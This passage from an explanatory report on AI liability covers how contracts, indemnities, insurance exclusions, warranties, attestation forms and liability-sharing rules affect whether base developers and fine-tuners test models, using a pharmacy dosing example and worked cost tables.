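The comparison between the base and fine-tuned models could therefore matter more to a patient in Florida than to one in Europe. Under the EU directive, it mainly affects how the companies split the damages. In a Florida negligence case, the integrator could use it to shift fault to the bankrupt fine-tuner, and the patient would bear that part of the loss.

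## How contracts and liability rules affect who does the testing

Companies decide which tests to run long before anyone is hurt and a court divides the loss. A company has more reason to test if it expects to pay for accidents, and how much it expects to pay depends on its contracts and insurance as well as the law.

### Licences and indemnities

Open licences usually offer a model "as is", which means the developer promises nothing about its quality. This clause doesn't bind the patient in the pharmacy example, but it would probably leave the fine-tuner without a claim for breach of contract. Whether it also blocks recourse between the companies depends on national law.

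An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another company's losses, usually when an outsider sues. According to Williams and colleagues, a provider's terms of service might indemnify its customers, or a large developer might require its customers to indemnify it. Some developers also disclaim liability for modified models, which Williams and colleagues take as a sign that these developers worry about what others do to their models.

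The exclusions in an indemnity can matter more than the promise. Suppose the fine-tuner had adapted a hosted copy of the base model, under a contract that covered claims over the model's answers unless the customer had modified the model. Fine-tuning would have both ended the protection and made the old dosing test unreliable. The provider would have a good reason for the exclusion, since it can't test every customer's changes, but a small fine-tuner might not notice that it now carried the risk alone. An indemnity may also have a low cap or cover only copyright claims, and it is worth nothing if the company that gave it is bankrupt.

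A contract can also undo a court's division of the loss. If the integrator had agreed to indemnify the fine-tuner against all claims, the fine-tuner could demand that the integrator reimburse it for any share of the patient's compensation a court had ordered it to pay.

### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from a company called Verisk. For 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

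| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

An overdose is a bodily injury, so the first or third form could leave the integrator uninsured. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusions' broad definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that this phrase may not require the AI to be the only cause. An insurer might therefore refuse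 to pay even if a careless pharmacist had contributed to the overdose.

It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. In July 2026 a Verisk vice president who had helped write them didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG and Chubb have the option to use them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, though AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to go elsewhere. Courts haven't yet tested the new wording, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* notes. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it.

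A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers model errors for up to $50 million. It also works with Mosaic, another insurer, on a policy for AI developers and vendors that initially covers up to 15 million euros, US dollars, or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Insurers often price such policies by running simulated tests of the product, so buying one can amount to an outside audit.

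These insurers need evidence that developers don't usually publish. Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' models could fail together. A company that insures 100 pharmacy applications could face 100 claims from one error in a shared base model. A signed dosing test would give the insurer a failure rate, and a bill of materials would show that the applications share a base model.

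Some underwriters already ask how companies govern their models and where the data came from, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here*. But an expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance had become a standard criterion. A fine-tuner may therefore not get a clear answer if it asks whether a dosing test would lower its premium.

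### When a test record becomes a promise

A signed test record can create liability of its own. A *warranty* is a promise in a contract that a fact is true or that a product will perform in a stated way. If the promise is broken, the customer can usually claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. A *misrepresentation* is a false statement of fact that persuades someone to enter a contract. The consequences are worse for a company that knew the statement was false, and an "as is" clause generally doesn't excuse fraud. The details vary by country.

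The fine-tuner in the pharmacy example could have made several statements to the integrator, with different results:

| Statement | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "The base model, c04d..., had no failures on 500 dosing prompts" | True, so no breach, unless the fine-tuner implied that the result applied to its own model |
| "The delivered model, 7be1..., fails fewer than 1 per cent of these prompts", as a term of the contract | A warranty, which the 12 failures suggest was false |
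| "We tested the delivered model for dosing safety" | A misrepresentation, and fraud if the fine-tuner knew that it had run no such test |
| Nothing about dosing | Usually no false statement, though a contract or law may require disclosure |

Whether a test result shows a breach depends on the contract's exact wording. The fine-tuned model's failure rate is likely between about 1.4 and 4.1 per cent, which is strong evidence that a promise of less than 1 per cent was broken but would not settle the matter if the promise had been 2 per cent. A contract should therefore identify the test as precisely as a signed record does, and specify how many failures count as a breach.

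The integrator would find it harder to sue over the base developer's published result. The two had no contract, and courts limit how far third parties can sue over a published statement. The result was also true. The integrator would have been better protected if its contract with the fine-tuner had included a signed list of the fine-tuner's own tests.

### The US government's attestation form

The US government has already tried using signed statements to make suppliers responsible for software security. A 2022 policy required federal agencies to collect a form in which software producers attested that they followed certain secure development practices from a framework published by NIST, the US standards agency.

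The form had legal force because it went to the government. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge, and a whistleblower can bring the case and keep part of the money. A company that signed the form without following the practices risked liability under the Act if the false statement was important to the government's decision to pay.

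The general requirement ended on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, called the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and said it ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now sets its own rules. It may still use the form, and its contracts may require a current software bill of materials on request. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

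The memorandum doesn't mention the False Claims Act. A company that signed a false form could presumably still face a claim under the Act if an agency had asked for the form and relied on it, but fewer companies will have to sign one.

The form is only a partial precedent for model testing. It covered how a company worked, so a producer could sign it truthfully and still ship a faulty product. A dosing test result is a narrower claim, which a customer can check by rerunning the prompts. But a private customer that receives a false test record can't use the False Claims Act and has to rely on its contract and ordinary law.

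### A worked example of who tests

How companies share liability can determine whether they test at all. In an example with invented numbers, an accident costs 1,000, the upstream company can run one test for 10, and the downstream company can run one for 15.

| Tests run | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Cost of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Upstream only | 6% | 60 | 10 | 70 |
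| Downstream only | 5% | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Both | 2% | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The total cost is lowest when both companies test. If the downstream company bears all the liability, it will test, because spending 15 reduces its expected loss by 50. The upstream company gains nothing from testing, so it doesn't spend 10 on it, and the total cost is 65. If the upstream company bears all the liability, only it tests, and the total cost is 70.

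Equal shares give both companies a reason to test. If both test, the upstream company expects to pay 20, which is 10 for its test plus half of the expected loss of 20. If only the downstream company tests, the upstream company expects to pay 25, which is half of the expected loss of 50. The downstream company expects to pay 25 if both test and 30 if only the upstream company does. Each company also does better by testing if the other one doesn't, so both test and the total falls to 45.

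This result depends on the companies being able to pay. If the downstream company has only 300 in assets, it can't pay its full share of 500. When the upstream company tests, the downstream company expects to pay 21 if it also tests and 18 if it doesn't, so it skips the test. Insurance could restore the incentive to test, as long as the insurer charges less to companies that test.

Contracts can change the outcome too. Suppose the law divides the loss equally, but the upstream company makes its customer indemnify it. The downstream company then bears the whole loss, and the upstream company stops testing. The customer could instead pay the upstream company to test. The upstream test would reduce the customer's expected loss by 30 at a cost of 10, so any price between 10 and 30 would benefit both. The customer would want proof that the test had taken place, which a signed record could provide.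 When weights are free, however, there may be no contract in which to arrange the test, and each downloader may hope that another one will pay for it.

### Making the company that skipped its test pay

Equal shares no longer lead both companies to test if the upstream test costs 20. Running both tests would still be best overall, with a total expected cost of 55 instead of 65. But the upstream company would expect to pay 30 if it tested and 25 if it didn't, so it would skip the test.

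One solution is to make a company pay the whole loss if it alone skipped its test, and to split the loss equally if both companies tested or neither did. Skipping would then cost the upstream company 50, so it would test. Negligence law already works a little like this, because a company that took reasonable care isn't liable.

The rule needs a reliable record of who tested, but not a perfect one. Suppose a court discovers a missing test with probability *q* and otherwise divides the loss equally. Skipping the test then costs the upstream company 25 + 25*q* on average. Testing costs it 30, so it will test whenever *q* is more than 20 per cent.

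A fake or useless test is a bigger problem. If the upstream company can satisfy the court with a test that costs 3 and finds nothing, it expects to pay 28 in total, less than the 30 it would pay with a proper test. Any useless test that costs less than 5 would also save it money. The court therefore needs to know what the test covered as well as whether someone ran it. In particular, it shouldn't give the fine-tuner credit for a test of the base model.

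The example also assumes that the upstream test reduces the risk of the final product. If fine-tuning invalidates the upstream result, the rule would force the base developer to pay for a test that helps nobody. If the result still applies, the test becomes better value as more products use the model. Under equal shares, the upstream test saves the base developer 15 per product, so a test that costs 20 is worth running for two products even without the special rule.

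### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety instead of dividing the cost of accidents. A base developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and a "domain specialist", such as a fine-tuner, can then raise it. The two share the revenue, which increases with the final level of safety.

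In the simplest case, the developer reaches safety level *b* at a cost of *b*², and the specialist raises it to *s* at a cost of (*s* − *b*)². The product earns *s*. If the companies split this equally, their profits are:

- Developer: *s*/2 − *b*²
- Specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, for a total of 0.5, because beyond that point extra safety costs each company more than its half of the extra revenue. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which is less than it had already reached, the developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply all 0.49. The specialist still complies because it makes a tiny profit.

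| Rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and product 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but by the same formulas safety falls to 0.38 if the regulator sets the required level at 0.38. If the required level is below 0.375, the developer does better by ignoring the rule. A required level of 0.5 or above can't reduce safety, provided that the companies still make the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule reduces safety.

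The last row shows why companies might welcome regulation. Each would like the other to do more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so. A rule that binds both solves this problem, and in the example it doubles safety and raises both companies' profits.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which companies invest in both performance and safety. Rules backfired when they applied mainly to the specialist and required slightly less than the companies would have done anyway.

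The model makes strong assumptions: that customers pay more for safer products, that costs rise with the square of the effort, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly. It also assumes that the specialist can only add to the safety the developer provides, although fine-tuning reduced safety in the pharmacy example. Laufer stresses in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

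The model is still a useful warning about the EU AI Act, which leaves most testing to the provider of the finished high-risk system. If regulators accept very basic tests from integrators, base developers may have less reason to run good ones. Whether this happens in practice is unknown.

### Proposals for dividing responsibility

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare three ways to deal with companies that modify models.

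| Option | Examples | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the modifiers | They register, report incidents and test for new dangers | There are thousands of them, and many know little about the base model |
| Regulate base developers | They allow for likely modifications in their risk assessments, restrict risky fine-tuning and check who their customers are | Many of these measures are impractical with open weights, and developers might forbid harmless changes |
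| Add no new rules | Governments clarify how injury law applies and publish voluntary guidance | Case law develops slowly, carelessness is hard to prove, and small companies may ignore guidance |

Regulating only base developers would also leave a loophole, because a developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance and require regulated base developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would add duties for modifiers only if enough harm still occurred. The researchers admit that confirmed cases of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Better lineage records would make such cases easier to identify.

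Under their sketch, a modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think it had created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register the modification and its intended use, and show that the risk was acceptable, for example by showing that the original developer's safety argument still held.

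The pharmacy's fine-tuner would probably fall outside these rules. Its base model may be too small for a law aimed at the most powerful models, and the fine-tuner didn't mean to weaken any safeguard. The sketch mainly covers severe risks such as help with weapons, so the patient would still depend on ordinary liability law.

Blycha and colleagues propose a register of AI systems and datasets in which each entry names at least one legally responsible person or company. While a system runs, software would check its actions against machine-readable legal terms. They argue existing technical standards can show that an AI agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

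A register entry for an open model would need to name several parties. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* separates the developer, which controls training and release, from the site that hosts the model and the company that builds a product with it. That company decides which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need human approval and what gets logged. An entry for the pharmacy's application could list who controlled each of these things, so the patient would know whom to ask for records, but it wouldn't show whose decision caused the overdose. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one limit of their design, and they haven't tested it in practice yet.

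### Whether records discourage honest testing

A company may avoid looking for problems if the results could be used against it. Proeve observes in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that companies won't share such data with insurers. Their fear has some basis. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety problem reported inside a company to deny its directors coverage.

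Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good documentation usually reduces a company's liability. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. Ignorance is not a safe defence in American negligence law either. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat's owner had failed to take reasonable care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, even though other tugboats commonly lacked one. A fine-tuner who doesn't retest a model may likewise fall short of reasonable care, even if hardly anyone else retests.

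These arguments work better for a company that expects good results than for one that suspects a problem. If the pharmacy's fine-tuner feared its model was unsafe, a test might create the document that led to punitive damages. The law could reduce this risk by treating a company more leniently if it tests, reports its findings and fixes the problem before anyone is hurt. Proeve suggests an independent body between companies and insurers, similar to a credit rating agency. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* similarly recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. A rating would let insurers price the risk without seeing every failed test, although a court could probably still order the company to produce the details.

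### Small companies and open models

Testing and paperwork also cost a small company more in proportion to its income. Williams and colleagues warn that such costs could keep start-ups out of the market and leave the largest companies with more power. The software industry disagreed about how burdensome the government's attestation form was. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, an industry group, didn't find it especially burdensome, because any organisation with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements. A fine-tuner with five employees and no such programme would find them harder to meet.

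It would be better to ask small companies for less. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could add its changes to the base developer's documents instead of writing new ones. A pharmacists' association could publish a set of dosing prompts and a scoring guide, so each fine-tuner would pay only to run the test and mark the answers. Still, a company that can't afford even a short dosing test probably shouldn't sell a model for dosing advice.

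Open developers have a more serious objection. Suppose 1,000 products in the worked example used one free model, and its developer had to pay half of every loss. Even if everyone tested, the developer would expect to pay 10 per product, or 10,000 in all, with no income from most of those products, so it would probably stop publishing its weights.

Assigning liability according to control would avoid most of these problems. The developer would answer for the file it released, and later companies would answer for their own changes. The developer could record just the file's digest, the tests it ran and a statement that the results don't cover modified versions. It would still be unclear who should pay if almost any fine-tuning makes a model unsafe. Some developers already test modifications before release to see whether they increase risk. A developer of open models could fine-tune a few copies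 on ordinary data, rerun its safety tests and publish the results, so that later companies would know how much of the original safety to expect after fine-tuning.
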